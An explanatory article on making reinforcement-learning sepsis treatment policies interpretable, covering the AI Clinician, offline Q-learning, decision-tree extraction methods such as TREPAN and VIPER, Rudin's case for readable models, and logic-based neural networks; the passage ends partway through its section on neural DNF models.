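# Explaining clinical reinforcement learning policies with logical rules and neural networks

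## How treatment policies are learned and what there is to explain

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns how to act from the rewards that follow its choices. It can use hospital records to learn a treatment policy, which is a function that gives a treatment action, such as a drug dose, for each patient state. Researchers often represent the policy with a neural network, a function with thousands of adjustable numbers called weights. The network outputs a dose without a reason for it. Neurosymbolic methods combine the network with logical IF-THEN rules, so that a clinician can read the reasons for a dose and reject it if they are bad. Researchers usually test these methods on sepsis treatment.

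### A patient with sepsis

*Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the international treatment guideline, defines sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction due to infection and estimates that there are about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. In septic shock, the circulation also fails and the risk of death is higher. Antibiotics treat the infection, but the intensive care team also has to keep blood reaching the organs. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to AI treatment advice, describes the two main treatments used for this: intravenous fluids, which maintain the patient's fluid balance, and vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that maintain blood pressure.

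*Delphi*, by Tao, Qin and colleagues, describes a sepsis system that combines rules with a network. It includes a worked example of a patient with a mean arterial pressure (MAP) of 55 mm Hg and a blood lactate of 3.8 mmol/L. MAP is the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat. Lactate rises when cells run short of oxygen, which happens in sepsis because low pressure delivers too little blood to the tissues. Clinicians also use the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which gives 0 to 4 points to each of six organ systems (brain, lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys and blood clotting), with more points for worse failure. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, by Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, revised the thresholds in 2025, but the older sepsis policies use the original score.

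Clinicians treating sepsis have to decide how much fluid and how much vasopressor to give a patient over the next few hours. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) answer part of this question. They recommend an initial mean arterial pressure target of 65 mm Hg in septic shock, and suggest 60 to 65 for patients aged 65 or over. They suggest at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram in the first three hours, which is 2.1 litres for someone who weighs 70 kg, and then a vasopressor if the pressure stays low. For a patient who still has poor blood flow to the tissues after the initial fluid, they suggest either a liberal or a restrictive fluid strategy, depending on the patient and the hospital. Clinicians therefore have to judge the exact dose at a given hour, and researchers have tried to learn this judgment from data.

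### States, actions, rewards and Q-values

Reinforcement learning divides the patient's stay into time steps. At each step $t$, a state $s_t$ describes the patient, an action $a_t$ is taken (here, a pair of doses), and a reward $r_t$ is given, a number that is high when treatment is going well. The policy, written $\pi$, maps states to actions. The goal is to maximize the total reward over the whole stay, not just in the next step, since a dose that raises blood pressure now may do harm two days later.

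Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, write the total as a discounted return, where $T$ is the last step:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for somewhat less. Nobody can know the return in advance, so the method works with its expected value. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward a model expects from taking that action in a state and following the policy afterwards:

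$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \pi\right]$$

Given good Q-values, the policy is easy to state: in each state, choose the action with the highest one.

One common way to get them is Q-learning, which Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, summarises in a single update:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

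Here $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. For each recorded step, the program adds the reward to the value of the best action available in $s'$, then moves its old estimate part of the way towards that sum. Over many repetitions, a survival or death at the end of a stay comes to affect the estimated values of the decisions that preceded it.

All this assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next (the Markov property). Two patients in the same state get the same dose, even if they reached that state in different ways.

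### The AI Clinician and its 25 actions

The standard sepsis set-up comes from a 2018 paper by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They selected 17,083 admissions with sepsis from MIMIC-III, an anonymised database of 61,532 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. For each admission, they took up to 72 hours of data around the onset of sepsis and divided it into four-hour windows. Each window held 48 variables, including age, earlier illnesses, vital signs and laboratory values. When a variable was measured several times in one window, they used the average (as for heart rate) or the sum (as for urine output).

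They then used a clustering algorithm to group windows with similar values into 750 states. The patient with a MAP of 55 belongs to the state with the nearest centre, and the policy uses nothing else about her.

An action combines the total fluid given over the four hours with the highest vasopressor dose in that time. For each treatment, level 1 means none, and the other four levels are quartiles of the doses patients received.

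| Level | Fluid (mL per 4 hours) | Vasopressor (µg/kg/min, as norepinephrine) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

Combining five levels of one treatment with five of another gives 25 actions. The top level is so broad that 600 mL and the guideline's 2.1 litres count as the same action.

The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards and a discount factor of 0.99. At that discount, survival 14 steps ahead, about the average length of a recorded stay, is worth 87 points now. If one ignores the discount, each Q-value corresponds to a chance of survival, so a value of 50 means a 75 percent chance.

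To find the policy, Komorowski and colleagues counted how often each action in each state led to every other state, and turned the counts into probabilities. They started from a random policy, calculated the value of every state under it, switched each state to its best action, and repeated this until nothing changed. The result was a table with one action for each of the 750 states. On average, the policy used less fluid and more vasopressor than patients ordinarily received. In a second database of 79,073 admissions, patients had received vasopressors 17 percent of the time, and would have received them 30 percent of the time under the policy. A doctor given such a recommendation will want to know the basis for it.

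The choice of reward also determines what a high Q-value means. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) defended using 90-day survival because short-term improvements in blood pressure or urine output can accompany worse survival later. Raghu and colleagues had instead given +15 for survival and −15 for death, with small rewards along the way for falls in SOFA score and lactate and small penalties for rises. With their constants, a lactate rise of 1 mmol/L lowers the reward by about 1.5 points, as much as a 12-point rise in SOFA score. A dose may therefore have the highest Q-value in their model partly because it tends to lower lactate, and an explanation that mentioned only survival would omit this.

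Much of the 2018 design is still in use. *medR* (2026), a study of reward design, uses the same grid of 25 actions on the newer MIMIC-IV records, and *The Mechanism Matters* (2026), which adds medical knowledge graphs to reinforcement learning, keeps both the grid and the four-hour windows. The windows are the weaker part because a half-hour drop in blood pressure can vanish in a four-hour average, and Komorowski and colleagues conceded in their reply that four hours is coarse. Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours and found that one- and two-hour steps gave the best overall performance and stability. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reports a more worrying problem from a simulated trial. Policies learned from records forced into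 a fixed schedule could adapt badly to the irregular timing of real decisions, and standard tests on similarly processed records did not reveal this.

### Learning from records only

A program can lose a million games while learning chess, but nobody can let one experiment with doses on septic patients. In *Reinforcement Learning Applications*, Li (2019) lists healthcare among the fields where collecting data on every scenario may be infeasible or unethical. Clinical work therefore relies mostly on offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy only from recorded cases. The clinicians' treatment choices in those records are called the behaviour policy.

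The Q-learning update takes the maximum over all next actions, including ones that doctors never chose in that state. The records hold no evidence about these actions, so their estimated values may be far too high, and taking the maximum favours estimates that are too high. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program would try the action, get a poor result and correct the estimate. Offline, the error remains and spreads to earlier states. Komorowski and colleagues dealt with this by leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. They reported that in 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had taken the recommended action more than 5 percent of the time. Later methods such as conservative Q-learning, which *The Mechanism Matters* uses, lower the values of actions with little support in the data.

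No such correction can account for information missing from the records. If doctors gave high vasopressor doses to patients who looked sicker than their recorded measurements suggested, the data will link high doses with death, and the program will have no data on the reason. Raghu and colleagues acknowledge that factors outside their 48 features could distort the result in this way. In the offline setting, any claim about how well a policy would do also relies on off-policy evaluation, which estimates performance from the behaviour policy's data. In 2019 Komorowski and colleagues described their system as "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients as a medical device.

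### Why the policy gives no reasons

Raghu and colleagues dropped the 750 groups and fed the 48 numbers into a neural network with two hidden layers of 128 units. For each patient state, the network returns 25 Q-values, one per action, and the policy chooses the action with the highest. A plain network of that size has about 25,700 weights. Each of the 128 units in the first layer mixes blood pressure with the other 47 inputs in different proportions, and the second layer mixes the results again. No part of the network stands for "the pressure is low". Even someone who printed every weight and followed the arithmetic could tell a doctor only that the chosen action had the highest Q-value.

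The AI Clinician's table is not really better in this respect, although it contains no neural network. Anyone can look up the action for state 412, for example, but that state is a region without a clinical name in a space of 48 variables, and its action depends on thousands of counted transitions.

Komorowski and colleagues offered a partial explanation. They trained random forests to predict when doctors would give a drug and when the system would, then ranked the variables by their importance to each prediction. The rankings show which variables mattered across all patients. In their 2019 reply, they agreed that the rankings don't provide an interpretation for individual patients, which is the level at which clinicians make decisions. For example, lactate may rank high overall but be irrelevant to a particular patient's dose.

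When a policy gives no reasons for its recommendations, doctors also cannot see where it is weak. Raghu and colleagues found that their network's choices diverged from the physicians' for patients with SOFA scores above 15, probably because the data held few such patients, and they advised that relying on it for these patients might be unwise. They could see this because they had sorted the results by severity, but a doctor shown a single recommendation could not. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, describes this opacity as a considerable barrier to clinical use, and *From Black Box to Bedside* (Lan, Yu and Charles) gives it as the reason for turning a sepsis network into small decision trees.

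Saulières sorts methods by what each aims to explain: one action (why this patient gets a vasopressor now), a sequence of actions (why her doses rose overnight), or the whole policy (what it does in general for patients with low blood pressure). Saulières also distinguishes policies that are themselves readable from surrogates, which are readable models trained to imitate a network that still makes the treatment decisions.

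### Predicates, rules and soft truth values

Logical rules start from predicates. A predicate is a statement that is true or false of a patient state, such as "mean arterial pressure is low". A Horn rule is an IF-THEN rule with one or more conditions, joined by AND, and a single conclusion. Tao and colleagues give this one:

IF pressure is low AND lactate is high THEN medium vasopressor.

The rule form omits OR by design, so two alternative reasons for the same dose need two rules, and a reader can check each rule separately. The patient with a MAP of 55 and a lactate of 3.8 meets both conditions, so the rule gives a dose level and two reasons that a doctor can dispute.

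A rule's value depends heavily on its source. A guideline rule is written from a clinical guideline or by clinicians. The SCCM list contains suggestions that can readily be turned into rules, such as starting with fluid and adding a vasopressor if the pressure stays low. That suggestion is conditional and rests on very low certainty evidence, and Prescott and colleagues warn that conditional recommendations are less suitable for rigid enforcement. An IF-THEN rule loses these qualifications unless its writer finds a way to keep them. An extracted rule is derived from a trained network or from its recorded choices. It can look identical to a guideline rule, but it has no expert panel behind it and carries over whatever the network got wrong.

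Rules with hard thresholds fit poorly with neural networks. If "low" means under 65 mm Hg, a patient at 64 satisfies the rule completely and a patient at 66 not at all. Training by gradient descent, the usual method for networks, changes each number a little in the direction that reduces the error, and a hard threshold gives no direction, since a small change nearly always has no effect. A soft truth value solves this. It is a number from 0 to 1 that says how far a predicate holds. Tao and colleagues obtain it from the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

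$$p_{\text{low MAP}} = \sigma\left(\frac{65 - \text{MAP}}{5}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A MAP of 64 now gives 0.55 and a MAP of 66 gives 0.45, so the jump has gone. A MAP of 55 gives 0.88. For "lactate is high", Tao and colleagues centre the curve on 2.5 mmol/L with a width of 2, so a lactate of 3.8 gives 0.66. AND becomes multiplication, so a patient with a MAP of 55 and a lactate of 3.8 meets the rule's conditions to a degree of 0.88 × 0.66 = 0.58. (Tao and colleagues round the two values up to 0.9 and 0.7 first and print 0.63.) The result measures only how well the patient fits the IF part of the rule, not the probability that the dose is right.

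### What counts as neurosymbolic

*Neurosymbolic AI in Medicine* (Jiménez-Ruiz, Alam and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as neurosymbolic if it integrates learning with reasoning. In its example, a neural network learns from chest X-rays to recognise fluid around the lungs, while a rule states that an enlarged heart and an obscured diaphragm together indicate such fluid, written as (A and B) → C. The rule offers a possible explanation of the network's output, and a doctor can check it against medical practice.

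The definition of "neurosymbolic" is unsettled. It is unclear whether the learning part must be neural, whether the reasoning must be strict logic or can use soft values, whether large language models count by themselves, and how closely the two parts must work together. The last question applies directly to sepsis. Lan and colleagues derive their trees from a network after it has been trained, which a loose definition would count as neurosymbolic and a strict one would call a neural system with a symbolic report attached. The label matters little as long as it is clear whether the network or the trees choose the dose.

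Fidelity is the measured share of states in which the rules and the policy network choose the same action. An explanation is faithful if its stated reasons are the ones that produced the decision. High fidelity does not prove that an explanation is faithful, because rules can agree with a network in 95 states out of 100 while giving reasons that did not affect its output.

Researchers disagree about how to combine logical rules and neural networks. Some favor extracting rules from the trained network, some favor using rules as the policy, and some favor letting clinical rules and a network decide together. Others favor keeping the network and testing it against logical statements, as *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) does. They also disagree about whether the rules match the policy, whether the terms in the rules mean what clinicians think they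 mean, whether rules improve treatment, and whether the explanations help clinicians decide.

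## The view that rules should be extracted from a trained network

One way to explain a treatment policy is to train the best network available, let it choose every dose, and fit a surrogate to its choices. The surrogate is usually a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the patient that ends in an action. Supporters of this approach don't want to give up accuracy for readability. The network can be as large as the problem requires, since nobody has to read it, and a hospital that later switches to a better network can extract a new tree from that one. Tao and colleagues also use rules derived from recorded behaviour, but their rules help choose the dose, whereas a surrogate only describes the choice.

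### What the clinician receives

The table below shows a small surrogate tree, invented for illustration, with dose ranges from the AI Clinician. The first question is whether mean arterial pressure is 65 mm Hg or lower, and the answer determines whether the next is about lactate or urine output.

| First answer | Second answer | Fluid (mL per 4 hours) | Vasopressor (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|---|
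| MAP 65 or lower | lactate above 2.5 | 180–530 | 0.08–0.22 |
| MAP 65 or lower | lactate 2.5 or lower | 180–530 | 0.001–0.08 |
| MAP above 65 | urine below 140 mL in 4 hours | 50–180 | none |
| MAP above 65 | urine 140 mL or more | none | none |

The patient with a MAP of 55 and a lactate of 3.8 belongs in the first row. Her path through the tree, read out as a rule, is:

IF mean arterial pressure is 65 or lower AND lactate is above 2.5 THEN give 180–530 mL of fluid and 0.08–0.22 µg/kg/min of vasopressor.

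Every path gives a Horn rule of this kind, and every patient fits exactly one rule. A doctor can look up the rule for one patient, or read all four to judge the whole policy.

The thresholds have to be in units that doctors use. Networks usually receive rescaled inputs, so a tree fitted to those inputs might test whether lactate is more than 0.4 standard deviations above average. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF*, a study of which heart failure patients benefit from treatment, avoided this by fitting its surrogate trees to the original measurements. Its trees apply at most three tests per patient, such as whether blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, is at most 37.5 mg/dL. *An Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Model for Warfarin Maintenance Dosing* (2024) extracted a tree from a network that adjusts doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and then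 rewrote the tree as a dosing table, the format practitioners already know from warfarin protocols.

Because the network still makes the decisions, a rule can cover patients for whom those decisions differ. *Conditional Average Treatment Effect Distillation for Hypothetical State-Intervention Targeting Under Budget Constraints* (2026) gives an example from diabetes prevention. A random forest, a model that averages many trees, selected people for an intervention on body mass index, and a small surrogate described its selections. The surrogate fitted the forest's predictions well ($R^2 = 0.892$), but one of its rules covered 80 people with a similar family risk of diabetes, and the forest selected only some of them. The rule describes the general pattern for those 80 people but does not explain the individual decisions.

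At the bedside, software could catch some of these cases by running both models on each patient and withholding the rule whenever the two doses differ. Even when the doses match, the rule might not be a faithful explanation.

### Why not learn the tree from the records?

A trained network can label as many invented cases as needed, so a tree extracted from it is not limited to the cases in the hospital records. Fitting a tree directly to the records would be simpler, but a standard tree algorithm divides the data at every question, so the questions near the bottom depend on very few cases. Craven and Shavlik made this argument in the mid-1990s, when researchers were already extracting rules from networks much smaller than today's.

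Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, built an algorithm called TREPAN on this idea. For each new question, it generated cases that would reach that point in the tree, drawing the values from the distributions in the training data, and used the network to label them. It considered at least 1,000 cases before settling on a question. It also extended the tree first where the gain in fidelity could be greatest. For each point $n$ in the tree, it calculated

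$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times \big(1 - \text{fidelity}(n)\big)$$

where reach is the share of all cases that arrive at $n$, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network.

TREPAN was tested on the records of 303 people examined for heart disease. The network classified 84.5 percent of new cases correctly, the tree extracted from it 81.8 percent, and a standard tree learned directly from the records 71.0 percent. The extracted tree was also smaller than the standard one, with about 12 questions instead of 17 or 18, and it agreed with the network on 94.1 percent of new cases. Part of its advantage came from a richer type of question, such as "are at least two of these three conditions true?". But another algorithm that used such questions without a network reached only 74.6 percent, so most of the gain probably came from the network. This is good evidence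 for extraction, although it concerns a diagnosis rather than a series of treatment decisions.

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) argue in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* that extraction reduces the work of checking a model. If each prediction comes with a separate explanation, somebody has to check every one. With a tree that approximates the whole model, that person can look for faults before anyone uses the model.

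They extracted a 31-node tree from a random forest that predicted the risk of type 2 diabetes, and the tree exposed a fault of this sort. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, it rated people as low risk if they had one of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician knew of no medical link, but suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor recently, who may have advised them on preventing diabetes. The records fitted this explanation, since patients in that group with no earlier visits had a higher risk than patients with one. A hospital that trusted the forest would have withdrawn preventive care from people who needed it. None of these diagnoses were among the forest's 40 most important variables, so a ranking like the one Komorowski and colleagues produced for the AI Clinician would not have revealed the problem.

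The same experiments also give reasons for caution. The forest predicted poorly, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.24, and a tree that describes it faithfully will reproduce its errors. The extracted trees also varied. When Bastani and colleagues repeated the extraction from the same forest with 20,000 sampled cases per question, two trees shared 67 percent of their questions on average, compared with 25 percent for an older method. Two doctors could therefore receive somewhat different reasons for the same prediction, depending on which cases were sampled.

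### From a single prediction to a policy

Each dose changes the patient's next state, so small errors can accumulate in a way they don't when a model diagnoses separate patients. If a tree has 95 percent fidelity to the network and its errors are independent, it will match the network at all 14 steps of an average stay only about half the time. After the first mismatch, the patient may enter a state that was rare or absent in the data used to fit the tree.

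Where a simulator is available, researchers deal with this by relabelling, a procedure known as DAgger (dataset aggregation):

1. Run the network in the simulator and collect the states it meets.
2. Label each state with the network's action.
3. Fit a tree to these pairs.
4. Let the tree choose the actions, and collect the states that follow.
5. Label the new states with the actions the network would have taken there, add them to the old data, and fit another tree.
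6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 many times and keep the best tree.

The network thus supplies corrections for exactly the situations that the tree's own mistakes create.

DAgger counts every wrong action as equally bad. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that it ignores the network's Q-values, which hold information about how much each error matters. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, put that information to use in an algorithm called VIPER. They give each state a weight:

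$$w(s) = Q(s, \pi(s)) - \min_{a} Q(s,a)$$

The first term is the value of the network's choice and the second is the value of the worst available action, so the weight is the most that a wrong action could reduce the value. Suppose that for a stable patient the 25 Q-values range from 86 to 90 on the AI Clinician's scale, which gives a weight of 4. For a patient in shock, the best action might have a value of 40 and the worst −20, which gives a weight of 60. VIPER then draws a new training set in which the second state is 15 times as likely to appear as the first, and fits the tree to that set. Because the tree has a limited number of questions, this weighting helps it use more of them on patients for whom the dose matters.

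Bastani and colleagues use a simple corridor to show that choosing between two policies by how often each agrees with the best policy can select the worse one. The largest reward lies through a door near the left end, and one almost as large lies at the right end. A policy of always going left agrees with the best policy everywhere except at the door but earns nothing, while always going right disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly as much as the best policy.

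In a version of the video game Pong reduced to seven numbers and three actions, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to match the network's perfect score, while DAgger without the weights needed 7,967. However, the weight depends on the worst action in a state, not on the action the tree chooses, so within one state a slightly low dose and a disastrous one count as the same mistake. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) corrected this by penalizing the tree for each action according to that action's own loss of value.

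Even the smaller Pong tree has 385 end points and so 385 rules. A computer can print the rule that applies in any state, but *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that deep VIPER trees are not interpretable in the stronger sense that a person can work through them unaided. The size needed depends on the task. Three nodes were enough to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart, but a simulated running robot took 9,757, and that tree still scored slightly below its network. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that if no tree of reasonable size fits the network well, the tree's performance suffers too.

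An extracted tree can also have faults of its own. In a simplified version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues used a theorem prover to find a losing position. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the tree moved the paddle back and forth and could miss the ball, a mistake the original network did not make. They repaired the tree by adding a question at the top. This was enough because they wanted the tree to replace the network. If a hospital still used the network to choose doses, the same fault in the tree would be a false alarm about the network, and repairing the tree would not change any dose.

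### What is missing when only records exist

Hospital records are enough for the first half of the procedure, which is to label the recorded states with the network's actions and fit a tree to them. In the second half, the tree chooses the actions, which would mean giving its doses to patients. The network can label any state, including an invented one as in TREPAN, but it cannot provide the state that would follow a dose nobody gave. A simulator learned from the records could provide only guesses about that state, and these would be worst for the treatments that doctors seldom tried.

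Most extraction methods still need an environment in which to run the policy, which clinical datasets don't provide. *ORCAID* (2026) is designed for continuous actions, which would suit drug doses better than five fixed levels, but it also collects its data by running the policy in an environment, then repeats the process in a DAgger loop. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson et al., 2025) observes that few interpretable methods were made for offline data.

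Li and colleagues compared VIPER with and without its relabelling loop on Pong, using trees limited to a size of 80. Without relabelling, VIPER scored −7.6, which means it lost. Standard VIPER did about as well as their own method, which scored the maximum of 21.0. Their method also works without relabelling, so penalising the tree according to how much value each particular action loses can make up for the missing loop, at least in Pong.

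The Pong trees' losing score would matter less for a surrogate, because those trees played the game themselves, while a surrogate never treats anyone. It only has to agree with the network in the states that the network's doses lead to. Relabelling can even harm a surrogate because, as Li and colleagues point out, it adds states that the network would never reach, and these still affect the shape of the tree. Losing the relabelling loop is therefore much more serious for someone who wants to prescribe from the tree than for someone who wants to use it to explain a network.

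In the experiments by Li and colleagues, even the fixed data came from the network's own play, whereas hospital data come from doctors' decisions. The AI Clinician would have given vasopressors far more often than the doctors did, so its patients would have passed through states that the records seldom contain. Extracted rules that match the network on the records may not match it in those states.

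### The sepsis trees of Lan, Yu and Charles

The clearest application to sepsis is a study by Lan, Yu and Charles, presented at two NeurIPS workshops in 2025, once as *Black Box to Bedside*. They trained deep Q-networks on intensive care stays from MIMIC-III and then fitted shallow decision trees to the results. Their baseline network chose the same action as the doctors in 23.1 percent of cases. They tried combining several networks and also added a behaviour-cloning term, which penalises the network during training for departing from the doctors' recorded choices. With this term, agreement rose to 90.6 percent and the policy's estimated value did not fall.

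That agreement is desirable because it makes a policy easier to evaluate. If a policy has one fixed action per state, importance sampling, a common form of off-policy evaluation, can test it only on stays in which the doctors made all the same choices. If agreement were independent from step to step, the baseline network would match a whole 14-step stay about once in 800 million, and the new one about once in four. Real agreement isn't independent, but the difference is still enormous. Matsson and colleagues note that other evaluation methods also become unreliable as a policy moves away from the recorded treatment. The baseline's value is therefore harder to estimate, which makes the comparison between the two networks less reassuring than it looks.

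Lan and colleagues built the trees using greedy, probabilistic and Q-regression methods. As these terms are usually used, a greedy tree predicts only the network's top action, a probabilistic tree predicts how likely the network is to choose each action, and a Q-regression tree predicts the Q-values, from which the action with the highest value is chosen. The trees reached a fidelity of at least 0.998, meaning they differed from the network in at most 2 of every 1,000 states.

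That is far above the 94.1 percent that Craven and Shavlik got with only two classes. Either the trees were unusually good surrogates or the network's policy had become very simple.

A tree with at most four yes-or-no questions on any path has at most 16 end points, so it can recommend at most 16 of the 25 standard actions. If the shallow trees were of that depth and the actions were the standard ones, the network must have used 16 or fewer actions in practically all states. If both percentages refer to the same states, the trees must also have predicted the doctors' own choices about 90 percent of the time. Four or five questions would probably not be enough to do that for 25 finely balanced doses, but they could plausibly be enough if most windows called for no vasopressor, or if the state included the previous dose and doctors mostly continued it. Matsson and colleagues found such a pattern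 in rheumatoid arthritis, where the previous treatment dominated one side of their tree.

Copying the doctors is only part of the explanation. The network differed from them in 9.4 percent of states. Even if all the trees' errors fell among those states, the trees would still match the network in about 98 percent of them, so the differences must have been simple too. Perhaps the network gave the usual dose for each broad type of patient, while individual doctors' doses varied around it.

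Results from Li and colleagues support the same conclusion. On the cart-pole task, a 15-node tree fitted to Q-values scored 12.5 out of 200, while a tree of the same size fitted to the network's actions scored 176.9. Small Q-regression trees tend to use most of their splits to separate good states from bad ones, leaving few to separate good actions from bad ones. Such a tree reached 0.998 on sepsis, so the actions there must have been easy to separate. The trees most likely describe the network accurately because its policy was simple. One could test this by measuring the share of states in which the network chose its most common action and the fidelity of a rule that repeated the last dose.

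### If a small tree is enough

A doctor may well prefer a simple policy, but it raises the question of why a network is needed. Matsson and colleagues leave the network out and fit trees directly to clinicians' choices. One tree predicts whether a patient's treatment will change, and another predicts what it will change to. The resulting policy recommends the most common treatment for similar patients or, among the few most common, the one followed by the best average outcome. In both sepsis and rheumatoid arthritis, they estimated that such policies would do better on average than current practice, while their estimates for policies from offline reinforcement learning varied too widely to be of much use. Their approach does not guarantee an improvement, and a policy that follows the records this closely can copy doctors' bad habits, which *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement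 Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) calls toxic mimicry. The network that Lan and colleagues trained to agree with doctors could do the same.

Supporters of extraction therefore face a dilemma. If a small tree matches the network almost perfectly, a hospital could use the tree itself, leaving no gap between the rule and the decision. If only a huge tree would match, the network may be worth keeping, but a small tree shown to the doctor leaves out much of what the network does. Their best reply is that nobody can tell which case applies before training the network and trying to extract a tree. The network may also be needed to find the tree. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama cite research suggesting that deep networks outperform simpler models because they are easier to train, not because simpler models can't represent the same solution. The heart disease results fit that idea, since the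 tree learned with the network's help was almost 11 percentage points more accurate than the one learned without it.

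## The view that the rules should be the policy

Some researchers would skip the surrogate and use the rules as the policy. Suppose such a policy gives the patient with a MAP of 55 a medium vasopressor dose because her pressure is low and her lactate is high. Those two conditions produced the dose, so there is no separate model that the explanation could get wrong. The main worry is that a policy simple enough to read may treat patients worse, though supporters often reply that this is exaggerated.

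### Rudin's argument

The argument goes back to Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. She argues that an explanation of such a model cannot match it everywhere, because an explanation that did could replace the model. If the two agree in 90 percent of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user doesn't know which.

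Comparing the two models' outputs would expose these cases, but it would miss an explanation that gives the right output for the wrong reason. Rudin considers this the more important problem. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, since age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data. Similarly, a surrogate for a sepsis network might attribute a dose to high lactate when the network had responded to a high SOFA score.

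Two of her other objections apply to a hospital ward. Doctors often know things that are missing from the database. If a doctor knows that a patient's heart pumps poorly, she can see that a fluid rule doesn't include this and give less. With a network, she can't tell whether the dose already accounts for it. Models with many inputs are more likely to be given wrong data. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries, so if one entry in a hundred is wrong, most forms will contain a mistake. At the same error rate, 38 percent of patients would have at least one wrong value among the AI Clinician's 48 variables, compared with 2 percent for a rule that uses two measurements.

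Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for tables of data with meaningful variables. The CORELS algorithm produced a list of three rules that used only age, sex and earlier offences and predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS. In Rudin's work on New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 percent. Readable models exposed mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

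She concedes that good rules are harder to find. CORELS looks for the rule list $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f \text{ misclassifies case } i] + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f)$$

where $n$ is the number of training cases and the size is the number of rules. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule has to correct at least 1 percent of the cases to be worth including. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses mathematical results to exclude most of them unseen.

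Rudin suggests a law that would ban black boxes for some high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a stricter version, which would require an organisation deploying a black box to prove that no readable model has similar accuracy.

Her evidence comes mostly from single predictions, where anyone can wait for the outcome and count the errors. For treatment policies learned from records, whether a set of rules "performs equally well" has to be estimated through off-policy evaluation. Her evidence from the grid and the courts therefore can't settle whether the trade-off is a myth in sepsis.

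### Logic that gradient descent can train

CORELS learns from cases with known answers, whereas a treatment policy has to learn from rewards. Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, do this with a network whose parts behave like logical operators. DNF stands for disjunctive normal form, an OR of several ANDs. Each node computes

$$\hat{y} = \tanh\left(\sum_i w_i x_i + \beta\right), \qquad \beta = \delta\left(\max_i |w_i| - \sum_i |w_i|\right)$$

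The inputs $x_i$ range from −1 (false) to 1 (true), and training adjusts the weights $w_i$. The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and a positive output counts as true.

$\delta$ determines whether the node works as an AND or an OR. For example, a node might have the inputs "pressure is low" and "lactate is high", each with a weight of 6. If $\delta$ is 1, then $\beta$ is 6 − 12 = −6. When both inputs are true, the sum is 6 + 6 − 6 = 6 and the output is almost 1. When one is false, the sum is −6 and the output is almost −1, so the node works as an AND. If $\delta$ is −1, then $\beta$ is +6 and one true input is enough to bring the output close to 1, so the node works as an OR. A weight of −6 negates a condition, and a weight of 0 removes it.

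Conditions can also be partly true. The patient with a MAP of 55 and a lactate of 3.8 scores 0.76 for low pressure and 0.31 for high lactate. Combining the two with AND gives 0.42, which still counts as true.

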